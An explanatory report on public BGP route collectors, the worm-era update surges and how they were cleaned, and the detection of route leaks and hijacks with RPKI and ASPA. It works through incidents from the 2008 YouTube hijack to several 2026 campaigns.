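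Holterbach, Alfroy and Pelsser (2025) report in *The Next Generation of BGP Data Collection Platforms* that the overall share is 1.2% and has been flat for two decades. They expect little improvement because both projects have become more selective about new volunteers. RouteViews replies that it is still looking for volunteers and mainly turns down those that would duplicate existing data or have unstable networks. During 2025 it gained 28 new sources of full tables and persuaded more than 50 existing volunteers to send full tables too, which improves the data but hardly changes the overall share.

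### Which vantage points to use

Few researchers process everything the collectors record. In May 2023 a typical vantage point sent about 18,000 updates an hour, and all the vantage points together sent billions a day. The total grows quickly because both the number of vantage points and the number of updates from each are rising. Alfroy and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published studies based on this data, and seven of the eight who answered had found that processing it took substantial resources. Some had picked vantage points at random, and two could not remember how they had chosen them.

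Much of the data is repetitive. Alfroy and colleagues picked 100 vantage points at random and examined two hours of updates from August 2022. They first counted an update as redundant if another vantage point had sent one for the same prefix within five minutes. Of the 100 vantage points, 74 sent mostly updates that at least two others also sent. That number fell to 23 when the updates also had to show the same path changes, and to 16 when the community labels had to match as well. Two vantage points can therefore be interchangeable for a study of who announces which prefix but not for a study of paths.

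The researchers then simulated a small Internet of 600 autonomous systems to find out how much a poor choice of vantage points would miss. Twenty vantage points picked at random revealed 12% of the links between peers, while twenty picked to reveal links found 56%. Choosing vantage points as far apart as possible did worse than choosing at random, because it favoured isolated networks at the edge over important ones in the core.

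Randomly placed vantage points in 1.3% of the simulated networks, which matched the real share at the time, revealed only about 5% of the peer links. The 2025 slides by Holterbach and colleagues describe a larger simulation of 6,000 autonomous systems, where vantage points in 1.2% of them revealed 16% of the peer links. Those vantage points also missed 24% of hijacks in which the attacker forges a path ending at the legitimate network. These percentages are not very reliable estimates for the real Internet because they depend on the size of the model, which gave the small simulation eight vantage points and the large one 72.

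Real data confirms that the public collections miss many links between networks. Alfroy and colleagues compared RIS and RouteViews with bgp.tools, a private service that received routes from about 1,000 routers. The private service had recorded 192,000 links that the public collections lacked, but was missing 401,000 that they had.

Alfroy and colleagues built MVP, a system that helps researchers choose vantage points by scoring how much their data overlaps. They reran four existing kinds of analysis with the vantage points it recommended, using the same volume of data as before. One analysis detected 35% more forged-path hijacks, with about a quarter as many false alarms. They avoided tuning the system to a single purpose because a selection that is ideal for one question often does badly on others.

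### How one fault becomes thousands of messages

When a link fails, every router that used it must find another path for each prefix on the far side. If the link carried routes to 1,000 prefixes, a single vantage point may send 1,000 announcements or withdrawals. It may send several times that number, because routers often try a series of worse paths before settling on one or giving up. When the link recovers, most of the routes change back. All this appears as a surge on a graph of messages per hour.

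Labovitz, Malan and Jahanian (1998) found in *Internet Routing Instability*, first presented in 1997, that the height of a surge is not a reliable measure of the damage. They logged BGP messages for nine months at five large exchange points in the United States. The Internet's routing tables then held about 45,000 prefixes, yet core routers exchanged three to six million updates a day. On one day the total passed 30 million in six hours, after which the recording system failed.

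Most of the messages were withdrawals of routes that were not in use. At Mae-East, an exchange near Washington, routers sent between 500,000 and 6 million of these withdrawals a day. In the most striking example, from another exchange on 1 February 1997, one provider announced 259 prefixes but sent 2.4 million withdrawals for 14,112 prefixes, an average of 170 for each.

Labovitz and colleagues traced part of the problem to one manufacturer's routers, which saved memory by keeping no record of what they had sent each neighbour. When a route disappeared, these routers sent a withdrawal to every neighbour, including those that had never received the route. The BGP standard permitted this. The manufacturer changed its software after the researchers presented their results.

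The researchers thought this design explained only a small part of the excess, because the same withdrawals often repeated every 30 or 60 seconds. They suggested several possible causes, including fixed 30-second timers in routers and badly configured modems on leased lines. But a follow-up study, which CAIDA summarises, suggests they may have underestimated the software's effect. Update volume fell by an order of magnitude after April 1997, mostly because routers of this kind sent fewer redundant withdrawals.

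The updates that did reflect changes in routes were most frequent from noon to midnight, Eastern time, and dropped at weekends. This pattern matched people's working habits, so heavy use of the network seemed to make routing less stable. A worm that filled links with traffic might have the same effect.

### The dispute over the 2001 worms

In September 2001 the routing analysis company Renesys published a report on surges in BGP updates during the Code Red and Nimda worm outbreaks. On 19 July, during Code Red, the rate of announcements rose eightfold over about eight hours. On 18 September, as Nimda started to spread, it rose faster and further. Cowie (2001), who worked on the report, told a network operators' mailing list that he was shocked by how little sustained effect power cuts and damaged cables had in comparison. BGPexpert's *Impact of Code Red and Nimda* (2001) noted that BGP was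 unstable for many hours during the worms, although it usually settles within minutes after even a large outage.

The July worm was the second version of Code Red. The report and a later paper by the group call it "Code Red II", but it is unrelated to the worm named CodeRedII.

The later paper, *Internet Worms and Global Routing Instabilities* (2002), proposes that the worms' abnormal traffic could make routers fail, and that these failures could destabilise routing elsewhere. In large simulations, such failures produced widespread instability similar to what the collectors had recorded. This makes the explanation plausible, but a simulation cannot establish how much of the recorded surge came from failing routers.

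Wang and colleagues examined that question for Nimda, using updates that a RIS collector in Amsterdam, rrc00, had received from 12 vantage points. The collector recorded 50,700 updates between noon and 1 p.m. on 18 September and 1.5 million between 2 and 3 p.m. The researchers sorted the updates by type and found that many repeated information the collector already had. The collector's sessions reset 30 times between 2:20 and 4:40 p.m., and after each reset the router at the other end sent its routing table again.

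These repeated tables came to 2.7 million updates, or 40.2% of the 6.67 million recorded that day. They averaged 90,000 updates per reset, about what one would expect from routers sending nearly full tables. Repeated tables made up roughly 80% of the updates from 2 to 3 p.m., the hour that had looked most dramatic. Removing them reduces that hour's count from 1.5 million to about 303,000.

Wang and colleagues then also removed duplicate announcements and those that left the path unchanged:

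| Hour | Updates without repeated tables | Also without duplicates and unchanged paths |
|---|---|---|
| 18 September, noon to 1 p.m. | 50,700 | 40,400 |
| 18 September, 2 to 3 p.m. | 303,100 | 226,700 |
| 18 September, 3 to 4 p.m. | 540,600 | 431,500 |
| 25 September, 6 to 7 a.m. | 1.1 million | 702,100 |

Even the strictest count rose more than tenfold on the afternoon of the Nimda worm, so Cowie and his colleagues were right that something had disturbed routing. But only 14.4% of the prefixes in AT&T's table changed path that day, and about 2,500 very unstable prefixes produced over 60% of the path changes. The slides do not explain an even busier hour a week later, well after Nimda's initial surge.

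Wang and colleagues concluded that Nimda may have seriously affected a small group of networks, and that BGP then spread updates about those networks' problems around the world. Cheng and colleagues later summarised this as showing that the worm caused no significant global instability, which is a little stronger than the figures support. Wang and colleagues also analysed only Nimda, so their results do not show how much of the July surge was real.

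The sessions had reset because rrc00 is a multi-hop collector, whose messages had to cross networks that the worm was congesting. Bush, who had worked on the study, wrote in *About the BGP peering sessions* (2005) that the worm's effects had been mild and that the root cause was one manufacturer's fragile software, which was designed for direct connections and not for sessions between continents. According to him, RouteViews and RIS responded by placing collectors at many exchange points. Cheng and colleagues' data suggests that this was a bigger change for RouteViews, because RIS already had collectors at exchanges in London and Paris in early 2001, while the two RouteViews exchange collectors in their study date from 2004.

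### The surge during Slammer

By the time Slammer spread in January 2003, researchers knew to remove repeated routing tables before counting updates. Lad, Zhao and colleagues removed them from eight days of RouteViews data for *Analysis of BGP Update Surge during Slammer Worm Attack* and still found a large surge in updates from every network they monitored. Withdrawals rose as well as announcements, which suggests that parts of the Internet had become unreachable.

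Some very small networks contributed far more than their share of updates. A South Korean university with about 30 prefixes averaged more than 4,500 updates per prefix on the day of the worm, up from 47 the day before. The university and a US Department of Defense network together announced less than 0.25% of all prefixes but accounted for over 6% of the updates. These two cases illustrate how the surge arose, but most of the updates came from other networks.

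The records for the university show a route repeatedly failing and recovering. In one series from AT&T, the route disappears, returns after 30 seconds, switches to another path at 141 seconds, disappears again at 167 and returns at 281. Every vantage point sent large numbers of updates for the university's prefixes. The university's usual provider also carried routes for about 190 other prefixes, and these changed little, so the fault was probably in the university's own network or in its link to the provider.

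By contrast, nearly all of the updates from the Defense Department's network that left the path unchanged reported a new value in the "aggregator" field, which identifies the router that combined several routes into one. Congestion inside the network was changing this value, and BGP passed each change on to the rest of the internet.

Route flap damping, a router feature, can stop such messages from spreading. The router adds penalty points each time a route changes and ignores the route once the total gets too high. With one manufacturer's default settings, each withdrawal adds 1,000 points, the router ignores the route above 2,000, and the total halves every 15 minutes. Lad and colleagues calculated that the university's route should have exceeded 3,000 points at one of AT&T's links. The updates kept coming, so AT&T had probably not switched damping on there. In simulations, damping at every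 router greatly reduced the number of updates but made routing slower to settle. Damping at only some routers helped less and could make matters worse.

### Removing the artefacts

Session failures are common even when no worm is spreading. Cheng and colleagues studied six RouteViews and RIS collectors over eight years and found that more than 30% of sessions failed at least once a month. At the main RouteViews multi-hop collector, half the interruptions lasted six minutes or less, but one in ten lasted at least 48 minutes. An analyst can easily mistake a gap of a few minutes for a quiet period, though a gap of several days is obvious.

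RIS marks the start of each new session in its data. RouteViews did not do so during the years of the study, so researchers had to infer resets from the updates. A method called Minimum Collection Time looks for the shortest period in which a router announces every prefix in its table, because this rarely happens except after a reset. Cheng and colleagues explain the problem with a router that has five prefixes:

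1. The router sends ordinary updates for three of the prefixes, the last at second 17. The session then fails.
2. The session is working again by second 25.
3. From second 26 to second 30, the router announces all five prefixes.

An analyst would delete the five announcements and mark seconds 17 to 26 as a gap. In a test on three months of data from 14 vantage points, an early version of the method detected over 94% of resets, with a false-positive rate below 5%. The method cannot recover changes that happened during the gap, which is a serious limitation when the event under study also broke the session.

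If nearly all of a collector's sessions reset together, the fault is probably in the collector or its own connection. Cheng and colleagues identified 72 such restarts at rrc00 between August 2002 and December 2008. From 2002 to 2006, RIS tried to avoid resets by switching off the keepalive timers. The sessions became less sensitive to lost packets, but some then failed unnoticed, and data could be missing for a very long time.

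The projects still archive the messages as they arrive, so anyone who downloads the files has to do this cleaning. Collector operators can reduce some of the noise at its source. Conway describes a RouteViews tool, Stampede, that checks 40 collectors every minute for the vantage points, prefixes and paths that generate the most messages. The team can then contact the network responsible, and in some cases the volume has fallen. According to APNIC, a single autonomous system caused most of one recent jump in storage use, and the team has not decided how much of this noise to keep. The messages are real, though many result from a configuration error or a software bug, and future researchers may want to study them.

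Faults can also enter the archive after collection. De Kock (2026) warned users in *RIS bview files 1-3-2026 and 21-5-2026 downloaded after 26-5* that some RIS table dumps from March to May 2026 might lack data from some vantage points if downloaded after 26 May. RIPE NCC had other copies and expected to restore the files. Until then, a researcher comparing two dumps could have mistaken a missing vantage point for a network that had lost its routes.

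## Detecting route leaks and hijacks from public data

Even after an analyst removes repeated tables and collector faults from a BGP archive, most remaining changes are legitimate, because operators switch providers, split prefixes and route around failures every day. A detector therefore has to compare each new route with some record of what the networks involved should be announcing, and that record is often incomplete or out of date.

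### Four kinds of anomaly

The example of the university and its hospital can illustrate the usual tests:

| Test | What triggers it | A harmless cause |
|---|---|---|
| Unexpected origin | The hosting company announces 10.20.0.0/16 as its own | The university has moved to a new network number |
| Unexpected more-specific prefix | 10.20.30.0/24 appears where only the /16 existed | The hospital has bought a second connection |
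| New link | A path shows the university next to a network that has never been its neighbour | The university has a new provider |
| Broken order | A path goes down from a provider to a customer and then up again | The analyst is wrong about who pays whom |

The test for whether the links in a path are out of order follows from the business agreements between networks. Starting from the network that announced the prefix, a path may climb from customer to provider any number of times, cross at most one link between peers, and then descend from provider to customer. Once it has crossed or descended, it may not climb or cross again. Researchers call such a path "valley-free".

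Take the furniture maker that leaked a route from one of its providers, North, to the other, South. Suppose the university is a customer of North. South's router then has the path "furniture maker, North, university", which an analyst reads from the right:

1. From the university to North, the path climbs, because the university pays North.
2. From North to the furniture maker, it descends.
3. From the furniture maker to South, it climbs again, which breaks the rule.

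A leaked route has the correct origin and prefix, and every link in its path is real, but the links are in the wrong order. To detect this, an analyst needs to know which networks are customers and which are peers. Contracts are usually private, so researchers have to infer most of these relationships from the paths.

A forged path can also obey the rule and still be implausible. *Enforcing the First AS in BGP AS_PATHs*, by Herdes, Walters and Zhang, examines a route from April 2026 for addresses belonging to the French operator Orange. Its path was 48237 1299 199524 270118 17072 41128. AS1299 is Arelion, one of the few networks with no provider of its own, so each network listed after it should be a customer of the one before. That would mean Orange, using a network number that was otherwise unused, was buying its connection from a Mexican Internet provider, which was buying from a Mexican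 hosting company.

Another path in the same series listed Cloudflare next to an unused network number owned by the American operator Charter. Herdes and his colleagues were writing for Cloudflare, so they could confirm that no such link existed without having to ask, as an outside analyst would.

### What signed records can and cannot reject

RPKI lets routers check announcements against signed records, which are more reliable than past behaviour. The holder of a prefix publishes a Route Origin Authorization (ROA) stating which autonomous system may announce it. The ROA can also set a maximum length, which permits announcements of smaller blocks inside the prefix.

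A router that performs origin validation classifies a route as valid if a ROA matches both its origin and its length. If ROAs cover the route's addresses but none match, the route is invalid. If no ROA covers them, the router has nothing to check the route against and normally accepts it.

Suppose the university publishes a ROA for its /16 and sets no maximum length. The hosting company's false /24 is then invalid, but so is the hospital's genuine /24 through its second provider, until someone publishes a ROA for it. Many invalid routes come from this kind of oversight.

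Origin validation checks only the last number in the path, and a hijacker can write any number there. A newer record, the Autonomous System Provider Authorization (ASPA), addresses this weakness by listing a network's providers, so that other networks can check the links in a path against the list. The table below assumes that the university has published both kinds of record, and that the network making the check received the route from a customer.

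| Event | Origin validation | ASPA check |
|---|---|---|
| The hosting company announces the hospital's /24 as its own | Invalid | No objection |
| It puts the university's number at the end of the path | Invalid, because the /24 is too small a block | Invalid, because the hosting company is not one of the university's providers |
| It does the same when the ROA permits blocks as small as a /24 | Valid | Invalid |
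| The furniture maker leaks the university's /16 | Valid | Invalid, if North has listed its providers |
| The hosting company announces the /16 under the university's number and omits its own | Valid | No objection |

In the last case, the hosting company pretends to be the university. Herdes and colleagues show that neither the neighbour that accepts such a route nor that neighbour's customers can detect the forgery with ASPA. The neighbour can instead detect it by checking that the first number in the path belongs to the network at the other end of the connection. The BGP standard permits this check but does not require it. Herdes and colleagues believe that Gcore, AS199524 in the Orange example, did not enforce it.

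Snijders (2022), in *Re: Yet another BGP hijacking towards AS16509*, doubted that ASPA could prevent path forgery at all, since routers compare the signed records with a path that is still plain text. An older post on Habr points out that a hijacker can copy a genuine path into a false announcement, which would then pass any check of the path alone. ASPA still makes forgery harder, because the hijacker needs a path that agrees with the published lists and a neighbour that will accept it.

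### YouTube, February 2008

None of these records existed when Pakistan Telecom diverted YouTube's traffic on 24 February 2008. *YouTube Hijacked* (Brown, Underwood and Zmijewski, 2008) explains that Pakistan's government had decided to block the site over a video. Pakistan Telecom apparently set up a route inside its own network that discarded packets for 208.65.153.0/24, the block that contained YouTube's web servers. At first this affected only Pakistan. YouTube announced the larger 208.65.152.0/22, so any router elsewhere that received the /24 would prefer it.

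RIPE NCC's *YouTube Hijacking* reconstructs what followed from the RIS archive:

| Time (UTC) | Change in routing |
|---|---|
| 18:47 | Pakistan Telecom announces the /24, and its provider PCCW Global passes it on |
| 18:49 | The false route reaches its widest spread among the RIS vantage points |
| 20:07 | YouTube announces the same /24 |
| 20:18 | YouTube announces the two halves of the /24 as /25s |
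| 20:51 | Pakistan Telecom's number appears twice in the false path, making it longer |
| 21:01 | PCCW Global withdraws the routes that Pakistan Telecom originated |

YouTube's /24 recovered only some of the traffic. Two routes now existed for the same prefix, so each router chose between them by other rules, such as path length. RIPE NCC's network kept the false route until 20:52, just after the false path became longer.

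The narrower /25s should have been more effective, but RIPE NCC later found a /25 route at only 21 vantage points, compared with 105 for the /24 and 112 for the /22. This is probably because many operators reject announcements smaller than a /24. A network under attack therefore can't rely on announcing ever smaller blocks.

A second timeline, on CircleID, gives 20:59:39 as the time of the withdrawal and reports that PCCW Global disconnected Pakistan Telecom. RIPE NCC found that routes from other Pakistani networks were still passing between the two companies, so the disconnection was at most partial. RIPE NCC last recorded the false announcement at 21:01:22.

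In the technical report *YouTube Hijacking*, Antony, Karrenberg and colleagues (2008) put the number of RIS vantage points at about 300, but they would not estimate how many sites had lost access to YouTube because the collectors record routes and no traffic. The archive shows that the evidence was available within two minutes, while YouTube took 80 minutes to respond. A test for either a new origin or a more-specific prefix would have raised an alarm on the first update.

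### A leak with the right origin

In November 2018 a Nigerian provider, MainOne, caused a leak that neither of those tests would have detected. According to *BGP Hijacking Explained*, MainOne had received Google's routes as a peer at an exchange point and accidentally passed them to its own provider, China Telecom. Traffic for Google from large parts of the world then went through China for about 74 minutes. The article also gives the number of Google prefixes as 74, so one of the two figures may be a copying error.

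China Telecom would have received the path 37282 15169, where 37282 is MainOne and 15169 is Google. The route crosses a peer link from Google to MainOne, then passes from MainOne to its provider, China Telecom. After crossing a peer link, a route may only pass from provider to customer. A ROA would have made no difference because Google was the correct origin. Had ASPA been in use, Google's list of providers would have been enough to detect the leak. A route received from a customer should have passed from customer to provider at every earlier step, and MainOne would not have been on Google's list.

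### Detectors that operators run for themselves

A network's own staff know which prefixes it announces and which neighbours it has, so they can judge a suspicious route better than an outside observer. ARTEMIS, an open-source detector from researchers in Greece and at CAIDA, relies on this knowledge. An operator gives it a list of the network's prefixes, network numbers and neighbours, and it compares the list with routes arriving in live public feeds. The 2018 paper on ARTEMIS reports real-world experiments in which its designers neutralised hijacks within a minute.

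Much of that speed comes from not waiting for someone to notice, investigate and decide. The owner's list also prevents many false alarms, because a planned change of provider doesn't trigger an alert if someone has already added it to the list. The list helps less with forged links further along the path, because no operator knows all of its neighbours' neighbours.

Without a detector, operators may first learn of a route leak or hijack from a complaint. APNIC's *RPKI vs social engineering* (2026) describes a July 2025 hijack that combined a false announcement with social engineering, and a user was the first to report it.

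An outsider who relies on one source can also raise a large false alarm. In May 2026 a message to the North American operators' mailing list, *[BGP Hijack] AS202734 hijacked multiple Chinese Carriers on May 16-17*, accused a network of announcing 3,948 prefixes that belonged to Chinese carriers and cloud companies. It cited the network's configuration as proof of premeditation. In a reply, Sun (2026) found that the routes had appeared only on a website run by the carrier Hurricane Electric, and found no evidence of diverted traffic. Tian (2026) also replied, explaining that a faulty filter had sent the network's internal routes to that site's collector, while stricter filters kept them from reaching any real router.

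Sun advised checking several independent sources before concluding that a route has spread across the Internet. That is sensible before accusing anyone publicly, but applying it as an automatic rule would delay some alarms and suppress others, including the one for the first trace of a campaign that began a few weeks later.

### From forged origins to forged paths

BGPKIT's *A 2026 BGP Hijack Campaign Against Chinese ISPs* (2026) reconstructs the campaign from RIS and RouteViews archives. Between 10 June and 7 July, two networks, AS402425 and AS198474, announced 13 /24s from the address space of China Mobile, China Unicom and China Telecom. None of the 13 had a ROA, so origin validation could not reject them.

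The announcements lasted a median of 5.5 minutes, and BGPKIT found them on 26 days. It replayed every five-minute update file for 12 of those days and used hourly samples for the other 14. RIS dumps its routing tables every eight hours, so a route that lasts 5.5 minutes has only about a 1% chance of appearing in a given dump, compared with about 9% for an hourly sample. A search of the dumps alone would have missed most of the announcements.

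BGPKIT first searched for routes originated by either network, and the results suggested that the campaign ended on 7 July. A second search, for either network anywhere in the path, showed that it had continued. From 19 July, AS402425 appeared in the middle of paths that ended with the legitimate carriers. The first example was 852 41095 402425 4837, where 4837 is China Unicom. Because the origin was correct, origin validation would not have flagged the route.

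The campaign also became much larger. The first six forged paths covered about 1.44 million addresses, whereas each of the earlier routes had covered 256. On 1 August a single table dump contained 1,294 affected China Mobile prefixes. The number had fallen to 76 by 29 September and stayed there until 14 October, after which the paths disappeared from the samples. BGPKIT says in its summary that the path search added four months of activity, but by its own dates the forged paths lasted a little under three months and the whole campaign lasted four.

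These figures are minimums, as BGPKIT acknowledges. For the forged paths it used one table dump a day from a single collector, so it would have missed any path that appeared and disappeared between dumps. The evidence for 19 July comes from one vantage point, AS852, which reported all six prefixes. A detector that ignored routes seen from only one vantage point would have avoided the false alarm about AS202734, but it would also have missed the 19 July event.

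A test for new links would have flagged AS402425 next to China Unicom. If China Unicom had published a list of its providers, a carrier that received the route from its customer AS402425 could also have rejected it. But an analyst cannot prove from the archive alone that two networks have no connection. A real but hidden link would produce the same path, and the event would then be a leak.

### A false route that passed validation

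On 28 August 2026 a hijacker took over addresses used by Softaculous, whose Virtualizor software manages virtual machines for hosting companies. The attacker used the diverted traffic to obtain a valid certificate for the company's websites and deliver a malicious software update to some customers (Madory 2026, *Latest BGP Hijack Targets Hosting Software Vendor*).

The addresses were in 162.55.0.0/16, which belongs to the hosting provider Hetzner. The false route was for 162.55.80.0/24, and its path ended in 6204 62390 24940, the last of which is Hetzner's number. Hetzner's ROA covered the /16 and allowed blocks as small as a /24, so routers classed the false route as valid.

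Certificate authorities such as Let's Encrypt try to guard against hijacks by checking a website from several places on the Internet. If a false route has reached only some of them, the results differ. In this case Hetzner was not announcing a /24, so the false /24 had no competing route and spread widely enough to determine the result of the check. Madory argues that a stricter ROA would have limited the spread enough for the check to work.

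The hijack had two main periods. The false route first appeared at 20:57 UTC on 28 August and came and went until Hetzner announced the same /24 at 08:44 the next morning. Hetzner had withdrawn its announcement by 14:10. The false route returned at 19:55 and continued on and off until Hetzner intervened again at 05:45 on 30 August.

The 33 hours in the title of Ipregistry's *A 33-Hour BGP Hijack Passed RPKI, Fooled Let's Encrypt, and Shipped Malware* run from the first announcement to the last withdrawal. The false route was active in two periods, separated by more than 11 hours, for a total of less than 22 hours.

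A monitor could have reported that Hetzner had a new /24 and a new neighbour, the small hosting company NexonHost (AS62390). Large networks often gain neighbours, so the new neighbour alone might not have worried anyone. A better clue, according to Madory, is that nearly all vantage points reached this /24 through NexonHost. Routes through an ordinary new peer would normally appear at only a few. Ipregistry adds that an ASPA check would have rejected the path if Hetzner had published its list of providers.

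### The Bitcoin mining hijacks

In November 2026 someone used false routes to divert Bitcoin miners to an impostor mining pool. A pool gives its members calculations to perform and shares out the rewards. The main first-hand account is Braiins' *SECURITY ALERT*, from a company that runs such a pool:

| Date in November | Area | Episodes | Mining sites affected per episode | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
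| 7 to 12 | Latin America, mostly Brazil and Argentina | 19 | 120 to 400 | 1.5 minutes to 3 hours |
| 16 | Brazil | 1 | 3 miners in a packet recording | 3 minutes |
| 20 | Mostly Europe | 4 | 1,050 to 1,600 | 6 to 49 minutes |

Braiins started from three machines in Brazil rather than from routing data. The machines had received settings that its pool had never sent, and they kept working at full speed while the pool recorded no work from them. The company then searched its records for other miners that had disconnected and returned in the same seconds. On 20 November it found more than a thousand sites, across hundreds of networks, that had done so together. A service with many customers can therefore use its own connection logs to detect a diversion and measure its effect on traffic, which a route collector cannot measure.

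UA.News' *Capacity of more than a thousand bitcoin miners redirected to fake pool*, which relays a CoinDesk article, gives the same dates and scale as Braiins. It also reports that the pool's provider announced a block of 4,096 addresses and the attacker announced a block of 256 inside it, the same pattern as in the YouTube hijack. At its peak, the diverted computing power was about 1/550 of the Bitcoin network's total, and CoinDesk estimated the possible proceeds at less than $17,000.

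Those figures show the scale of what the company describes as a widespread threat. Braiins sells mining products and offers the fixes it recommends. The press account takes its measurements from Braiins, so it doesn't independently confirm the company's claims. The weakness is real, because the common version of the mining protocol gives a miner no way to verify which pool it has reached.

### How far RPKI reaches

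IPinfo, which sells data about Internet addresses, reports that 65.0% of routed IPv4 addresses were in RPKI-valid routes on 28 September 2026, up from 53.1% a year earlier. Much of the increase came from China, where the share rose from 3.7% to 83.0%. Outside China, it rose from 58.0% to 63.2%.

About a quarter of the addresses still outside valid routes belong to the US Department of Defense. The department began announcing most of them in 2021 to watch for misuse. It runs no services on them, so this part of the gap matters little to ordinary users.

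A valid route can still be hijacked. IPinfo found that 16.2% of the IPv4 routes covered by RPKI had ROAs that permitted smaller blocks nobody was announcing, the condition that the Virtualizor attacker exploited. Protection can also lapse without causing an outage that would alert anyone. Saudi Telecom's ROAs for six large blocks disappeared in the spring of 2026 and did not return until September, but the routes kept working.

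ASPA is at a much earlier stage. The number of networks with published provider lists grew from 131 to 3,272 in the year to September 2026, but that is only about 4% of the Internet's autonomous systems.

### Why incident counts mislead

IPinfo's most useful result for detection is that invalid routes typically spread very little. A typical valid route appears at 596 vantage points and a typical route with no ROA at 595, but a typical invalid route appears at two. Among invalid routes with the wrong origin, 71% reach only one. Counting every invalid route as an incident would give a route that almost nobody used the same weight as the YouTube hijack.

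Spain has the highest share of invalid IPv4 prefixes, at 28.2%, but its figure fell to 0.057% when IPinfo counted addresses instead and weighted them by how many vantage points had each route. Many invalid routes are a network's own mistakes. The Italian operator WIND TRE, for example, announces 34 routes in its address space that its own ROAs do not permit.

*Right the Ship* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses 17 months of data to separate invalid routes that cannot be malicious hijacks from those that remain suspicious. A suspicious route is one with no evidence of legitimacy, which does not prove that it is a hijack.

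IPinfo attributes the low visibility of invalid routes to networks that reject them. That is probably most of the explanation, given how closely the other two figures agree. But some invalid routes, like the internal routes that AS202734 sent to a single collector, may never have been meant to leave a network. Their low visibility would not be evidence of how well other networks filter.

Low visibility can also hide real harm. *Risk of Stealthy BGP Hijacking under Incomplete Adoption of Route Origin Validation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes hijacks that divert traffic from networks whose own routing tables look normal. Suppose network C rejects the hosting company's invalid /24 and keeps the university's /16. C sends the hospital's packets to the next network along that route. That network does not check origins and has accepted the /24, so the packets go to the hosting company.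 A vantage point at C still reports only the legitimate route. As more networks adopt origin validation, collectors may record fewer hijacks partly because the networks that supply their data reject the invalid routes.

This uncertainty affects the security company Curator's figures for the third quarter of 2026. The Russian technology site CNews reports in *Curator зафиксировал аномальный рост числа глобальных BGP-инцидентов* that Curator recorded 11 global route leaks and one global hijack, a total the company considered unusually high. That quarter, the number of networks that carried out hijacks was 38.2% lower than a year earlier, and the number that leaked routes was 6.4% lower.

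Curator attributes the fall in the number of hijacking networks to RPKI. The difference between the two percentages supports this, since origin validation stops many hijacks but hardly any leaks. However, fewer attempts and attempts that spread less far would look the same in the vendor's figures. The count of global hijacks also depends heavily on definitions. The quarter included the Virtualizor attack and most of the campaign that BGPKIT traced, so Curator's count of one global hijack must leave out at least one of them, unless Curator classed the forged paths as leaks.

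### Anomaly and intent

In June 2026 Telegram's founder, Pavel Durov, accused the Indian company Reliance of sabotaging access to the service for millions of people outside India. LatestLY's *What Is BGP Hijacking?* reports that network experts confirmed that AS18101, which belongs to Reliance Communications, had made invalid announcements of Telegram's addresses. But they did not agree that the company had meant to affect other countries, and some thought a configuration error was more likely.

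Durov argued that the sabotage seemed intentional because Reliance had ignored several reports. He also suggested a commercial motive, citing Reliance's ties to Meta, which owns the rival service WhatsApp. The ignored reports are weak evidence of intent, since an inattentive operator would ignore them too. The argument from motive is weaker still, because Meta invested in Jio Platforms, which is part of Reliance Industries, a separate company from Reliance Communications.

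India had temporarily blocked Telegram at the time, and Madory places the case among hijacks that are "intentional, but also accidental". In these hijacks, an operator deliberately creates a false route to enforce a block in its own country, then accidentally lets the route spread to other networks. Pakistan Telecom appears to have done the same in 2008.

Evidence of intent usually comes from outside the BGP archives. In the Virtualizor case, the fraudulent certificate and the malicious update leave little doubt that the diversion was deliberate. Routing data can occasionally help too. On 6 July, AS402425 and AS198474 stopped a burst of announcements in the same second, which suggests that one person or group controlled both but doesn't identify them. For Telegram, the public evidence establishes that AS18101 made false announcements, and a domestic block that leaked abroad is a simpler explanation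 than sabotage.

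## Who runs the observatories, and who may use the data

BGPKIT reconstructed the hijack campaign from routes that volunteer networks had contributed to other organisations' archives. Neither kind of observatory began as a monitoring service for the whole Internet, and both depend on people who keep supplying addresses, routes and money for the benefit of others.

### Addresses on loan

Brian Kantor, one of the founders of the amateur radio network whose addresses the telescope uses, worked at UCSD for 47 years. According to CAIDA, in 2011 he led the creation of Amateur Radio Digital Communications (ARDC), a non-profit, to support the network. ARDC owns the address block and holds it for the benefit of amateur radio and digital communications, and recording background radiation is a side use.

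ARDC has benefited mainly from UCSD carrying the network's traffic. Its main cost is the forgone income from the addresses, which rises with the price of IPv4 space. ARDC has sold part of the block and lends a growing share of the rest to its members, so the telescope has shrunk for reasons unrelated to research. CAIDA also relies on ARDC's database to identify subnets that have users, which it must exclude from the recordings.

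ARDC still supports new research. CAIDA's *Internet Voyager for Gathering Cyber Threat Intelligence*, a proposal for distributed telescopes and honeypots, reports that ARDC has lent the project a /22 (1,024 addresses) for three years.

### Routes from volunteers

The Network Startup Resource Center at the University of Oregon runs RouteViews, with money from the US National Science Foundation, Google and other donors. RIS belongs to RIPE NCC, an address registry.

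A network that joins RouteViews gives up some staff time and commercial privacy. It must run stable equipment and keep its entry up to date in PeeringDB, a public directory of networks. RouteViews then adds the network's routes to a public archive. Smith suggests that operators consult this archive before negotiating with another network, because it can reveal that network's providers, peers and customers, but this also means that a contributor's rivals can use it to study the contributor.

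The benefit to the contributor is less definite. Operators can use RouteViews to see how their announcements look from elsewhere, whether or not they contribute. Smith says operators who find the tool valuable join to make it more valuable. They contribute mostly out of goodwill, which is probably enough because joining takes little effort. Hosting a collector doesn't require much either. The host supplies a virtual machine with at least 16 gigabytes of memory, a port at an exchange point and about 10 megabits per second of connectivity, and RouteViews thanks the host on its website.

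The volunteers who contribute to RouteViews have agreed only to certain uses of their networks. CAIDA wanted to send test packets from the RouteViews collectors through those networks to learn where traffic actually goes. The software worked, but RouteViews did not have the contributors' permission. No written policy governs the sessions between the collectors and the contributing networks, and the contact details are too incomplete to ask everyone. CAIDA's *Global Measurement Infrastructure (GMI) Design Project Monitor Specification Report* describes this attempt and warns that substantial US government funding could erode the trust RouteViews depends on.

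The same document discusses BMP, the protocol that reports every route a router has received. CAIDA concluded that public projects were unlikely to adopt BMP because it can expose private connections, backup providers and labels that encode customers' identities. That may be too pessimistic, since some networks already share routes with bgproutes.io through BMP.

### Who may read what

Data are harder to access the closer they come to users' own communications. Anyone may download the RouteViews archive, which holds about 50 terabytes of compressed data. Its BGP messages describe networks, and CAIDA considers them too aggregated to raise concerns about personal information. The contributors also intended their routes to be public.

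A packet at the telescope carries its sender's address, which may belong to a single household. Before sharing recordings widely, CAIDA disguises the addresses with CryptoPan, a method that ensures two addresses that shared a prefix still share one afterwards. A researcher can then count senders and group them by network without knowing who they are.

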